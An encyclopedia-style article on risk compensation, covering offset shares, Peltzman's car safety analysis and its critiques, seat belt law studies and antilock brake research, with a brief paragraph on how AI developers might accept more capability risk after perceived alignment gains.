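# Risk compensation, from road safety and finance to AI development

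## What risk compensation is and how it is measured

Risk compensation is the tendency to take more risk when one feels safer. A driver who fits studded winter tires gets a better grip on an icy bend and may then take it faster, giving up some of the added safety. Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, describes a Swedish team that secretly timed cars on a curve and found this pattern. Cars with studded tires went faster but were still less likely to skid than cars without studs. In a 2000 lecture surveying the subject for injury prevention researchers, James Hedlund summed up the theory as the hypothesis that people "use up" the additional safety by acting more riskily.

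James Gibson and Laurence Crooks described the idea in 1938, before it had a name. They argued that better brakes would not in themselves make driving safer, because drivers would learn the new stopping distance and keep the same relative margin. Replying to arguments of this kind in 1949, R. J. Smeed accepted that drivers tend to go faster on better roads, but saw no reason why the extra accidents should exactly cancel the ones prevented. Most of the later dispute is about how much of the safety benefit is offset. According to Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), Lave and Weber first put the hypothesis in economic terms in 1970. The economist Sam Peltzman made it famous in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), which applied it to American car safety rules. Researchers have since looked for the effect in sport, medicine, banking and flood control.

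Risk compensation could also occur in artificial intelligence (AI) development. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system reliably does what its developers or users intend, and capability risk is the chance of serious harm from building or deploying a more capable system. A developer that believes AI systems have become easier to align or control (a perceived alignment gain) might accept more capability risk, whether or not the belief is true. Much would depend on how much the developer holds back because of safety concerns (its restraint), since a developer already going as fast as it can has no restraint to give up.

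### What risk compensation is not

Risk homeostasis, proposed by the psychologist Gerald Wilde, is the stronger claim that people return to a fixed target level of risk, so in the long run a safety measure changes their behavior but not their accident rate. A 2023 study of mask wearing, *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, distinguishes risk compensation, a pattern of behavior in which one action lowers the chance of harm and induces another that raises it, from homeostasis, a psychological mechanism that might produce the pattern. Evidence that people compensate a little is therefore not evidence that they have a target level of risk. A 2024 systematic review, *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours*, still confuses the two by attributing the target level to Peltzman, whose theory doesn't include one.

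Moral hazard means taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss, even though the loss is no less likely. If a cyclist buys a stronger lock and starts parking in a rougher street, that is risk compensation, because the lock makes theft harder. It is moral hazard if the cyclist buys theft insurance and stops using the lock, because insurance does nothing to prevent theft and only means that the insurer pays for it. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) attributes the problem to the insurer's inability to observe how careful the customer is. Government guarantees for banks raise the same difficulty.

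Crowding out, which is distinct from risk compensation, happens when other people's safety work replaces one's own. For example, a shopkeeper might stop salting the pavement outside the shop once the city begins to salt it. Nobody walks any faster on the ice, but the pavement is less safe than it would be if both salted it. Crowding out and risk compensation can each reduce a safety gain, and accident figures alone don't show which one did.

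### The offset share

The size of the effect is easiest to state as an offset share, the fraction of the expected safety gain lost to changed behavior:

offset share = 1 − (observed risk reduction ÷ risk reduction expected at unchanged behavior)

Suppose engineers expect a device to cut deaths by 40% if everyone goes on behaving as before, and deaths in fact fall by 30%. The ratio is 30/40, or 0.75, and the offset share is 25%. The same device could have led to quite different results:

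| Change in deaths (expected: 40% fall) | Offset share | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 50% fall | −25% | People became more careful |
| 40% fall | 0% | No net effect of behavior |
| 30% fall | 25% | Partial compensation |
| No change | 100% | The whole gain lost |
| 10% rise | 125% | The measure backfired |

Evans uses an equivalent formula, in which the actual change in safety equals (1 + f) times the expected change. The offset share is therefore −f. Evans calls f "human behavior feedback" and objects to the term "risk compensation" because it builds an explanation of the effect into its name. The objection is fair, since a measured offset share does not show what people were thinking.

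Offset shares in real cases cover most of the range. In one test that Evans reports, drivers waiting at a junction chose the last moment at which they would cross in front of an oncoming car. When the experimenters gave the drivers' car its full acceleration, the physical safety margin grew by 0.50 seconds, but drivers accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, offsetting about 74% of the added margin. In a five-year count at 400 painted and 400 unpainted crosswalks, cars struck about twice as many pedestrians on the painted ones, after adjusting for the number of people crossing. This points to an offset share above 1. Evans suggests that the paint made pedestrians feel safer without making drivers more careful, although engineers may also have chosen to paint the more dangerous crossings.

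Negative values also occur. Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh (2023) describe delivery drivers who met a safety target. Those who had picked the target themselves also began to use their turn signals and seat belts more. Garza and colleagues think the sense of having chosen made the difference.

The formula's weak point is the expected reduction, which researchers have to estimate, usually from laboratory tests or the physics of a crash. If the estimate is too high, the error looks like risk compensation. In the example above, if the tests overstated the device's effect and the true effect was 30%, the formula would still give an offset share of 25%, even though nobody had changed their behavior.

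The formula also fails when the expected reduction in risk is zero, because it divides by that reduction. This happens with insurance, which does not make an accident less likely, and with safety devices that don't work. People may still feel safer and take more risks as a result. The psychologist Dieter Klebelsberg, whose model Vrolix summarizes, distinguished objective from subjective safety because danger grows whenever the feeling of safety increases more than safety itself. When the expected reduction is zero, the only sensible figure to report is the added harm.

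### Harm per trip and number of trips

People can respond to a safer car by driving it less carefully or by driving it more. The first response lowers what legal scholars call the care level, how cautiously someone does an activity each time. The second raises the activity level, how much of it they do. Steven Shavell introduced the distinction in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), an analysis of accident law. If the law makes drivers pay only for accidents they cause through carelessness, a careful driver has no reason to consider the accidents that one more trip may cause. They will keep adding trips until another would be worth nothing to them, which is more driving than is best for society. Some of the harm falls on third parties, people exposed to a risk who neither chose it nor gain from it.

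The offset share can differ greatly depending on whether deaths are counted per trip or in total. If the device that should have cut deaths by 40% cut deaths per trip by 30%, the offset share per trip is 25%. If people also make 20% more trips because driving now feels safer, total deaths are 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84 of the old number. That is a fall of 16%, so the offset share in total deaths is 60%. With 43% more trips it would reach 100%, although each trip would still be safer than before.

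In the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011), Wilde imagines a new cigarette that carries half the risk of death of the old one. Smokers respond by smoking twice as many, fewer of them quit, and some non-smokers start, so deaths from smoking rise. This thought experiment proves nothing about real smokers, but it shows how a study that measured deaths per cigarette could find that the risk had halved even though total deaths had risen.

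The right count depends on the question. A regulator who wants fewer deaths needs the total. An economist would add that the extra trips are worth something to the people who make them, so an offset share of 60% does not mean that 60% of the benefit was wasted.

### Two explanations

Peltzman explains compensation as a rational trade-off. Drivers want to survive, but they also want what Peltzman calls driving intensity, which includes speed, thrills and a shorter journey. Driving more intensely is less safe. A seat belt or a padded dashboard reduces the safety lost, so drivers choose more intensity, just as people generally buy more of a thing when its price falls. Suppose a device halves the risk at any given intensity. A driver who then drives 50% more intensely runs 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of the old risk, for an offset share of 50%. A driver who doubles the intensity is back at the old risk,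 and one who triples it is at greater risk than before. As Vrolix notes, Peltzman's model doesn't specify how large the response will be.

The strongest objection is that the model assumes people respond to changes they can hardly perceive. The chance of dying on a given trip is tiny, and a driver won't notice a device that makes it slightly smaller. Evans remarks that the prospect of a $20 fine does more to control speed than the link between speed and death. Evans also doubts that drivers are optimizing at all, and finds it hard to imagine a drunk driver speeding up to get home at 1:42 a.m. rather than 1:45. An economist can answer that drivers need not calculate if they can feel the difference, as they can with better brakes. This is a good answer, but it limits the theory to changes that people can feel.

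In Wilde's explanation, people regulate risk the way a thermostat regulates temperature. They have a target level of risk, which depends on what they expect to gain and lose from safe and risky behavior, and they adjust their behavior until the risk they perceive matches it. The resulting accidents later affect how much risk people perceive, but they don't affect the target. Only a change in the target, and not a safer road, can therefore lower the accident rate permanently, and Wilde recommends rewarding accident-free driving. The best-known evidence comes from Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries dropped sharply at first because drivers took extra care on roads that seemed more dangerous, but accident rates returned to their earlier level within about a year.

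That episode shows that people respond to perceived danger, which hardly anyone denies, but it does not show that they aim for a fixed level of risk. The long-run record is strong evidence against a fixed target. Evans points out that American road deaths per unit of distance were over 900% higher in 1921 than in 1988. No plausible conversion from distance to hours on the road removes a gap that large. Wilde preferred to count accidents per head of population, and argued in the ILO Encyclopaedia that this rate had shown no downward trend after allowing for periods of high unemployment. But American road deaths per head fell by more than half between the 1960s and 2012.

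Defenders of risk homeostasis can always explain contrary evidence by saying that the target level of risk has changed. In *Risk homeostasis and the purpose of safety regulation*, Adams finds the theory plausible but concedes that nobody can test it, because nobody can measure the target. This is the theory's most serious problem. Accident figures refute the theory if researchers infer the target from them, but cannot refute it if the target is a private feeling.

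### When people compensate

If Peltzman's theory does not specify the offset share and the evidence rules out Wilde's claim that it always tends to 1, the share has to be found case by case. Hedlund proposed four conditions that help predict where it will be large, and Vrolix lists them with a rule of thumb for each.

- The measure is visible. People do not compensate for something they have not noticed. Few drivers know whether their car doors contain steel beams.
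- They feel its effect. It makes the task easier, or more awkward, or changes how safe they feel while doing it.
- They have a motive to change. Someone late for work can use a faster car, while someone out for a gentle drive may have no use for it.
- They control the situation. A driver on an open road can speed up, but a passenger on a train with new brakes cannot.

Each rule identifies a circumstance in which compensation is unlikely, but none gives the size of the compensation when all four conditions hold. Evidence for the visibility rule is good, since Evans knew of no safety change invisible to road users that had produced a measurable response. Vrolix cites other researchers, including Rune Elvik, who add that people respond more to measures that prevent accidents than to measures that make injuries less severe. This fits the condition about felt effects, since a driver feels the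 tires grip on every bend but may never experience an airbag deploying.

### Why it is hard to measure

An offset share compares what happened with what would have happened had people not changed their behavior, which nobody can observe. Researchers can instead compare accident figures from before and after a measure. Hoyes and colleagues point out in *Risk homeostasis theory* that this gives the researcher no experimental control, because it is often hard to establish what else changed at the same time. A recession, a new drunk-driving law or a rise in fuel prices can shift road deaths by as much as the measure under study. Serious accidents are also rare, so a small study may miss a real change. Many researchers therefore record speed or following distance, which are easy to observe. But a driver who goes slightly faster in a much safer car may still be safer overall, as the Swedish drivers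 with studded tires were.

The length of a study can also bias its result. People need time to discover what a new device lets them do, and changes in activity level can take longer still, as when a family moves further from work because the road has improved. A study that ends before these changes happen will underestimate compensation. Ending early can also produce an overestimate. Someone who stopped counting deaths a few months after Sweden switched to driving on the right would have wrongly concluded that the switch saved lives.

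Self-selection is probably the most common source of error in measuring risk compensation. Cautious people tend to buy safety equipment, so its users may have fewer accidents regardless of the equipment, which hides any compensation. Sometimes the bias runs the other way and looks like compensation. German insurers found more crashes among cars with antilock brakes than among similar cars without them, but Evans notes that riskier drivers may have chosen to buy the brakes.

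Averages can also hide a response. Dulisse (1997), in *Methodological issues in testing the hypothesis of risk compensation*, argues that the hypothesis can be correct even if some people subject to a safety measure don't compensate. If one driver in ten speeds up a great deal and the other nine change nothing, the average speed rises only slightly, but people near the faster driver face a much larger risk.

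Experiments that assign safety equipment at random avoid self-selection, but they are rare outside the laboratory. In laboratory simulators, drivers can crash without getting hurt, so they don't face the danger that drivers on the road weigh against speed.

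## Car safety standards and seat belt laws

The United States began to regulate car design for safety in the late 1960s. According to the economist David Henderson, writing for Econlib in 2023, the federal government required seat belts for all occupants, a steering column that absorbs energy in a crash, a windshield that resists penetration, a padded instrument panel and a dual braking system. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would be 20% higher without such devices, so the devices should have cut deaths by about a sixth (1 − 1/1.2 = 17%) if people drove as before. Sam Peltzman tested this in 1975 and concluded that the devices had saved no lives on balance.

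### Peltzman's projection

Peltzman used earlier years to estimate how many people would have died without the standards. The method had four steps:

1. Take the death rate per mile driven for each year from 1947 to 1965, before the standards, and fit an equation that relates it to income, alcohol consumption, the share of young drivers and other influences, plus a long-run trend.
2. Put the later values of those influences into the equation, to project what the death rate would have been from 1966 to 1972 without the standards.
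3. Compare the projection with the actual death rate. If the actual rate is lower, the standards saved lives.
4. Repeat the comparison separately for people inside cars and for pedestrians.

*Automobile Safety Regulation*, a chapter of a LibreTexts online textbook, explains that the method needs a rate because Americans drive more miles each year, which makes a simple count of deaths a poor measure of how safe driving is. But a rate per mile leaves out any deaths that result from extra driving.

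The actual death rate was about the same as the projected one. Peltzman's most confident conclusion, quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". Engineers had expected the death rate to fall by a sixth and Peltzman found no fall, so the offset share is about 100%.

The fourth step helps to explain the missing benefit. Peltzman found that deaths inside cars fell below the projection, while pedestrian deaths rose above it and there were more nonfatal accidents. We would expect this pattern if the devices worked but drivers took more risks, because a seat belt doesn't protect the person the car hits. If the devices didn't work, deaths both inside and outside cars should have matched the projection. According to the economics blog Cafe Hayek (2006), the result shocked safety specialists.

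Even on Peltzman's own figures, risk compensation need not account for the whole 100%. Peltzman thought the engineering forecast was too high both because drivers responded to the added safety and because people would have bought some of it without a law. If a buyer would have ordered seat belts anyway, the law saves nobody in that car, but the driver hasn't become any more reckless. In a booklet published later the same year, Peltzman described the evidence more cautiously, as broadly consistent with "some increase in driver risk-taking".

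### Re-analyses of the national figures

The result depends heavily on the projection. Suppose the death rate had been falling by 3% a year before the standards. Over seven years, that trend would lower the rate by 19%. Now suppose that without the standards the decline would have slowed to 0.5% a year, for a total fall of 3%. Standards that cut deaths by a sixth would then have brought the total fall to about 19%, matching the projection. Peltzman's method would have shown no benefit, even though the standards had worked as the engineers expected.

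*Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reconstructed Peltzman's equations and found them too unstable to be useful for prediction. It also objected that he had chosen some variables arbitrarily and omitted important ones. Graham and Garber (1984), in *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation*, found that reasonable changes to the model greatly changed the results. Their own analysis of death rates indicated that the standards had saved tens of thousands of lives during the 1970s.

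Robertson (1977) also disputed the pedestrian result, in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*. Peltzman had counted motorcyclists among the people outside cars, and their deaths will rise if more people take up motorcycling, however carefully everyone else drives. Robertson changed the model to account for motorcycles and removed indirect measures that distorted the results. In the revised analysis, regulation had reduced deaths inside cars and had no effect on pedestrian deaths. Robertson saw no evidence of riskier driving, which would put the offset share near zero.

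Two economic studies in the 1980s also rejected a full offset. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some compensation in the yearly figures, but the engineering benefits appeared to "swamp" it, which implies an offset share above zero and well below 100%. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or no compensation.

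Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?*, drew on research in economics and cognition to build a broader model of how drivers respond to safety. They acknowledged that their estimates were imprecise, which is hard to avoid with national data because there is only one death rate per year and one set of new standards to study. Winston and colleagues reported in 2006 that most tests of car safety policies had found some compensation. The re-analyses give good reason to reject Peltzman's estimate of a full offset, but they can't distinguish no offset from an offset of 30 or 40%.

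Peltzman no longer defends the statistics in his 1975 study. In Peltzman and Strong's interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he calls the study "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. He still defends the theory, and says that critics accept it and dispute only the size of the response in particular cases. That fairly describes Crandall and Graham, but less so Robertson, who denied that the data supported the theory at all. Peltzman also denies that the study was an argument against wearing seat belts.

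### Seat belt laws

A seat belt protects only people who wear it, and for years most Americans did not. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, report that only 19% used one in 1985, although federal law had required belts in new cars since 1968. An unused belt also gives the driver little reason to feel safer. If the engineering forecasts assumed more belt use than there was, some of the missing benefit in Peltzman's result was a forecasting error.

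The first US state law requiring people to wear seat belts took effect in New York in December 1984. By 1995 every state except New Hampshire had one, and 68% of Americans wore belts. Because the states acted at different times, researchers could compare states that had a law with states that didn't yet, which tested the laws' effects much better than a single national change would have.

The best-known study of these laws is Cohen and Einav's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003). Using data on belt use and road deaths for all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997, they first measured how much the laws increased belt use. "Primary" laws, which let the police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, raised it by about 22 percentage points. "Secondary" laws, which let the police fine unbelted drivers only after stopping them for something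 else, raised it by about 11.

They then estimated what the added belt use did to deaths per mile. The answer depends on the method, as these estimates of the effect of a 1% increase in belt use show:

| Method | Deaths inside cars | Deaths outside cars |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing states directly | +0.11% | +0.16% |
| Allowing for lasting differences between states | −0.05% | −0.12% |
| Also using only the changes in belt use that the laws produced | −0.13% | −0.04% (not distinguishable from zero) |

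People are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous. This may explain why the first row shows more deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists with higher belt use, so the result is weaker evidence for Peltzman than it appears. The second method controls for lasting differences in danger between states, but not for a state responding to a bad year by promoting seat belts, so Cohen and Einav prefer the third. They think some earlier reports of compensation, including one Garbacz published in 1992, came from ignoring the effect of danger on belt use.

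The third method works only if states did not pass their laws in response to rising deaths. Cohen and Einav looked for such a pattern and found none. A government survey of the laws' origins indicated that their timing depended mostly on politics and crowded legislative agendas. Cohen and Einav also repeated the analysis for pedestrians alone, which addresses Robertson's complaint about motorcycles, and again found no significant effect. Accident counts from 17 states showed no significant effect either, although they are less reliable than death counts because many minor crashes go unreported.

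A finding of "no significant effect" does not rule out a modest one. Given the margin of error in the last row, a 1% increase in belt use could have raised deaths outside cars by as much as 0.2%. About 35,000 people inside cars and 5,000 outside them died each year, so at that upper limit the added deaths would have offset about a fifth of the lives saved. One of Cohen and Einav's results is close to this limit. When they related deaths directly to the laws, one version of the analysis showed 8.4% more deaths outside cars in states with primary laws. The increase disappeared in another version, and they concluded that something other than belt use accounted for it, though they could not say what.

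Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced these results and added 22 years of data, a period in which 21 states moved from secondary to primary laws. They found that primary laws cut deaths inside cars by 5 to 9%. The effect of secondary laws was smaller and varied with the statistical method. For people outside cars, most of their estimates were close to zero. The main exception was that when they gave populous states more weight, three of four estimates showed more deaths outside cars after a state upgraded to a primary law, so compensation remains possible in some places.

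Anderson and colleagues found that deaths inside cars were about 5% lower in the year a primary seat belt law took effect and more than 8% lower after four years or more. This is also evidence against Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis, because the benefit of a law should fade if drivers gradually offset the added safety by taking more risks.

### How much of the expected benefit was lost?

These studies allow a rough calculation of the offset share. Laboratory evidence suggests that wearing a belt cuts a front-seat occupant's risk of dying in a crash by 40 to 50%. Take 45%. In the average state about 31% of people wore belts before the law, and a primary law would raise that to 53%. If driving did not change:

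deaths before the law = 1 − (0.45 × 0.31) = 0.86 of the level with no belts

deaths after the law = 1 − (0.45 × 0.53) = 0.76 of that level

That is a fall of about 11.5%. Anderson and colleagues measured a fall of 5 to 9%, which implies an offset share between 22% and 57%. Cohen and Einav measured 5.9%, which implies a share of 49%.

These figures probably overstate risk compensation, because other things can make a law save fewer lives than expected. The 45% applies to front seats, while the death counts include people in the back, whom many of the laws did not cover. States also had a reason to exaggerate belt use, since federal money depended on it. And if the most dangerous drivers are the last to buckle up, a law mostly increases belt use among people who were unlikely to crash.

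There is good evidence against that last explanation for young people. The blog Healthcare Economist (2008) quotes research by Carpenter and Stehr on high-school-age Americans. It found that the laws increased belt use most among those most likely to crash, such as drinkers, and that deaths in this age group fell by 8%. Earlier research had found that cautious adults were more likely to obey the laws.

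A similar gap appears in the government's forecasts. The federal road safety agency estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 5,536 lives a year, while Cohen and Einav estimated 1,500 to 3,000. Treating the agency's number as the expected gain gives an offset share of 46 to 73%, but it would be a mistake to attribute all of that to risk compensation. Cohen and Einav trace the difference to the agency's data. The agency had inferred belt use from drivers in fatal crashes, and the resulting rate differed from the one observers recorded at the roadside.

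### Can crash data detect compensation?

Maheshri and Winston argue that most research on car safety could not detect compensation even if it were large. The chance of dying on the road has two parts:

chance of death = chance of a crash × chance of death in a crash

Crash tests measure only the risk of death once a crash happens. So do studies based on police accident reports, because drivers who avoid crashing don't appear in them. Suppose a belt cuts the chance of death in a crash by 45%, but people who wear one drive less carefully and crash 30% more often. Their overall risk of death is then 0.55 × 1.3 = 0.715 of what it was, a fall of 28.5%. The offset share, meaning the part of the expected benefit lost to extra crashes, is 37%, yet both methods would still give a reduction of 45%.

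In 1986 Leonard Evans compared belted and unbelted people riding in the same car and found that belts cut deaths by 42%. Comparing people in the same car removes differences in how severe the crashes were, but it cannot show whether the belts made the crash more likely. Maheshri and Winston also doubt that statistical corrections can help, because almost anything that predicts whether people wear a belt also predicts how they drive.

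This part of their argument is convincing, but it barely weakens the finding that compensation for seat belts is limited. That finding rests mainly on the studies of state laws, which count deaths across the whole population and so include the effect of any change in the number of crashes. Maheshri and Winston consider those studies credible. Their argument does mean that the 42% can't be cited as proof that drivers don't compensate, because Evans's comparison didn't test that.

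Maheshri and Winston trust population-wide figures only when a policy varies in a way unrelated to other causes of accidents, as when states adopt a law at different times. This standard weakens Peltzman's conclusion, because he used population-wide figures but relied on one national change and a projection. By the same standard, re-analyses that applied his approach to national data, such as Garbacz's, are weak evidence that riskier driving offsets only a small share of the safety gains.

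Maheshri and Winston go further and treat the gap between the two groups of studies as a sign of how much compensation the crash-based ones miss. They compare reductions in deaths of 40 to 60% in crash-based and laboratory research with about 10% or less in the studies of laws. Most of this gap arises because the studies measure different things, a difference Maheshri and Winston concede but say can't explain it. The larger figures measure the effect of a belt on the person wearing it. The smaller ones measure the effect of a law across a state, where many people already wore belts and many others still don't after the law passes. As calculated above, a 45% benefit per wearer amounts to only about 11.5% per primary law, so the relevant comparison for compensation is between 11.5% and the measured 5 to 9%.

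They also point out that belt use rose from about 70% to 92% between 2000 and 2023, while road deaths fell by only about 2%. This comparison is weak evidence, as they partly acknowledge, because it doesn't account for other changes. Americans drove more miles in 2023, and the death total includes pedestrians, whom seat belts cannot protect.

Despite this criticism, crash tests are still useful for measuring compensation, because they come close to supplying the expected reduction needed to calculate the offset share. It is a mistake, though, to use that figure to forecast how many lives a law will save.

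Maheshri and Winston think American regulators are repeating this mistake with automatic emergency braking, which will be compulsory in new cars by 2029. They contrast a simulation in which the technology cut pedestrians' risk of death by up to 85% with their own population-wide research, in which driver-assistance systems reduced accidents of all types by 11 to 14%. Here too, the figures measure different outcomes, so the gap between them doesn't show how much of the safety benefit is offset by riskier driving. A fair test would compare forecast and actual pedestrian deaths once the brakes are in use.

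## Antilock brakes, airbags and racing cars

Death counts can show that a safety measure saved fewer lives than expected, but not what drivers did differently. To learn this, researchers have observed people driving with and without particular devices. Most of this work concerns antilock brakes, which briefly release a wheel that is about to lock. This lets the driver steer during a hard stop and usually stop sooner on a wet road. Drivers can also take advantage of the brakes by going faster or following more closely, so Hedlund's conditions suggest that drivers will respond more to them than to steel beams hidden in a car door.

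### Taxis in Munich and Oslo

The strongest test took place in Munich in the 1980s. Aschenbrenner and Biehl randomly assigned taxi drivers to otherwise identical cabs with or without antilock brakes, which avoided self-selection. They collected accident records from 1981 to 1983, then data on acceleration, driving behavior and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

*Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* (Evans, 1998) cites an earlier German analysis that predicted that fitting antilock brakes to every car could cut severe crashes by 10 to 15%. But Vrolix reports that the Munich cabs with antilock brakes had slightly more accidents than the others, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Taken at face value, this result implies an offset share of about 100%.

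The true figure could be much lower. The prediction concerned severe crashes, while the taxi study counted all accidents, and Evans notes that the crashes the brakes seemed to add were milder than the ones they prevented. If so, the brakes reduced the total harm. Vrolix, however, describes another year of the company's records, which showed no difference in severity. A 10% reduction could also easily go undetected in one company's records, because each group would need roughly 700 crashes for it to stand out from random variation, assuming both groups drove equally far.

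The evidence on behavior is clearer. Drivers with antilock brakes went faster, turned more sharply in curves, kept to their lanes less accurately and braked extremely hard more often. They also got into more situations where someone had to act quickly to avoid a collision.

Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways in which drivers compensated, including paying less attention when they felt safer and overestimating how safe they were in certain conditions. Inattention may offset only part of a real improvement, but a driver who overrates the brakes on ice can lose more safety than the brakes provided. In the later records, the cabs with antilock brakes did have more accidents on slippery roads. The study was meant to test Wilde's claim that drivers return to a fixed level of risk, but its accident counts are too imprecise to distinguish an offset share of 100% from one of 60%.

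For *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997), Sagberg and colleagues filmed 213 taxis on the road to Oslo airport and questioned the drivers when they arrived. Taxis with antilock brakes followed the car ahead by 2.2 seconds on average, compared with 2.8 seconds for the others, a difference of about 13 meters at 80 km/h. The two groups drove at the same speed, perhaps because dense traffic prevented the drivers from choosing their own.

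Drivers with antilock brakes also changed lanes and wore seat belts less often, but Sagberg and colleagues found that the drivers' backgrounds or other features of the cars might explain both differences. The researchers did not raise this doubt about the following distances, but nobody had assigned the taxis at random, so drivers who like to follow closely may have preferred cars with better brakes.

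The Oslo study also tested the idea that drivers compensate more for devices that prevent accidents, such as antilock brakes, than for those that only reduce injuries, such as airbags. The distances drivers kept from the vehicle ahead supported this idea.

### Ordinary drivers

Smiley and Rochford tested 80 people on a closed course in Canada. Half drove with antilock brakes after hearing an explanation of their benefits, and half of that group also practiced emergency stops for 30 minutes. The people who had practiced with antilock brakes drove faster. Issues in Science and Technology's *Auto Safety and Human Adaptation* describes a similar test-track result, in which drivers went only slightly faster on wet surfaces, but enough that their emergency stops were as long as with standard brakes. The extra speed offset 100% of the improvement in stopping distance, although the drivers could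 still steer while stopping. A track without traffic also gives people who have just learned what a device can do an unusually good opportunity to try it out.

The US road safety agency wanted to know whether the same thing happened on public roads. For its first study, Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues measured the speed of passing cars in Ohio with a laser and used their license plates to find out which had antilock brakes (*NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*, 2001). Cars with antilock brakes were slightly faster at every site, but the differences were not statistically significant. Drivers of newer cars went significantly faster, which matters because newer cars also tend to have more safety equipment.

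In the second study, *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2*, Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2002) lent instrumented cars to twelve long-distance commuters for two months. Each person drove one month with antilock brakes and one month without, and half started with antilock brakes. The researchers disabled the antilock system by removing a fuse and hid every sign of it in the car. They told drivers which brakes each car had, as part of a list of features like one a car salesperson might give, but never mentioned that the study was about brakes. They blamed the change of car after a month on a faulty sensor.

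The antilock brakes made no significant difference to speed, acceleration, steering, following distance, lane changes or overtaking. On the stretches of road the researchers compared, the average speed was 66.46 mph with antilock brakes and 66.49 mph without. Drivers with antilock brakes left slightly longer gaps, the opposite of the Oslo result, but average gaps were available for only half of the drivers because of sensor failures.

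Twelve people is a small sample, but Mazzae and colleagues argue that their method was sensitive enough to detect differences between age groups, since drivers aged 18 to 25 averaged about 3 mph more over the whole trip than those aged 40 to 60. This shows that the study could detect a difference of 3 mph, but not that it could detect one of 1 mph. A difference of 1 mph would still matter because braking distance grows with the square of speed, so going from 66 to 67 mph lengthens it by about 3%. The result for speed is still fairly persuasive because the measured difference was close to zero. The evidence on following distance is much weaker.

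### Why the results differ

| Study | Drivers | Experience with the brakes | Result with antilock brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich | Taxi drivers, assigned at random | Daily work | Faster and rougher driving |
| Canadian test track | Volunteers | Explanation, and practice for some | Faster driving after practice |
| Oslo | Taxi drivers, not assigned | Daily work | Closer following, same speed |
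| Ohio roadside | Passing motorists | Varied | No significant difference in speed |
| Ohio commuters | Twelve people who drove with both | One month each | No significant differences |

These results conflict less than they appear to. In both the Oslo and Ohio studies, drivers with antilock brakes went no faster in ordinary traffic. The studies that found a response mostly involved people who had reason to know what the brakes could do. Taxi drivers spend all day on the road, and the Canadian volunteers had practiced.

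The Ohio commuters had almost no chance to learn how antilock brakes differ from ordinary ones. The two feel the same until a wheel starts to lock, and in twelve driver-months the antilock system activated only 17 times, mostly when someone braked over a bump or broken surface. Only one activation involved avoiding a crash. When the researchers asked about the cars' brakes afterward, just two drivers distinguished between the two systems.

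A national telephone survey for the same research program found that many Americans did not know what antilock brakes did, and 18% of drivers did not know whether their car had them. Drivers who misunderstand the brakes can still compensate for them, since some owners wrongly believed that the brakes let them follow other cars more closely.

Motive probably matters as well. A taxi driver who saves a few minutes can pick up the next fare sooner, and the Oslo drivers were likely to be pressed for time, according to *Issues in Science and Technology*. A commuter in a line of cars gains little by driving closer to the car in front. Taxi drivers are therefore a good group in which to look for compensation, but a poor guide to how much motorists in general compensate.

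### Antilock brakes in crash records

If most motorists barely respond to antilock brakes, crashes should have fallen once the brakes became common, but early American figures were disappointing. According to Mazzae and colleagues, a 1994 analysis by Kahane found that cars with antilock brakes had 24% fewer fatal multi-vehicle crashes on wet roads but 28% more fatal crashes in which a single car ran off the road.

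Driving too fast could explain the second figure, but so could steering. A frightened driver may brake hard and turn sharply. With ordinary brakes, the front wheels lock and the car slides straight on, but with antilock brakes it turns and may leave the road. The agency staged emergencies on a test track and in a simulator, and found that people sometimes steered too much but rarely left the road as a result. Its tests also found that antilock brakes lengthened stopping distances on loose gravel by 27% on average. Neither finding clearly explained the missing benefit. In a further agency study in 2000, antilock brakes did appear to reduce run-off-road crashes. But Vrolix reports Australian research from 2004 that found 36% more of these crashes with antilock brakes which, together with other increases, was enough to cancel the benefit.

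Evans compared seven General Motors models that lacked antilock brakes in 1991 and had them as standard in 1992. This limits self-selection, because buyers of the 1992 cars got the brakes whether they wanted them or not. On wet roads, cars with antilock brakes were 32% less likely to run into the car ahead but 30% more likely to be hit from behind. Rear impacts could have risen even if drivers with antilock brakes drove no differently, because a car that stops faster gives the driver behind less time to react. An offset share calculated from these crashes would therefore include losses not caused by risk compensation.

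Crashes on dry roads are a better sign of riskier driving. Vrolix reports that in the same research, cars with antilock brakes were about 23% more likely to hit a moving car ahead of them on a dry road, with a margin of error of 15 points. The researchers thought the drivers were following more closely or going faster. This fits the Oslo findings, but with that margin the true increase could be small or even zero.

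A British survey by the research organization TRL found about 3% fewer accidents among drivers with antilock brakes, though the difference could be due to chance. Younger men, who knew the most about how the brakes worked, had significantly fewer accidents with them. Women had about 18% more, an increase just short of statistical significance. These results suggest that some of the expected benefit was lost because drivers didn't know how to use the brakes. If the main problem were drivers skillfully exploiting the brakes, those who understood them best should have benefited least.

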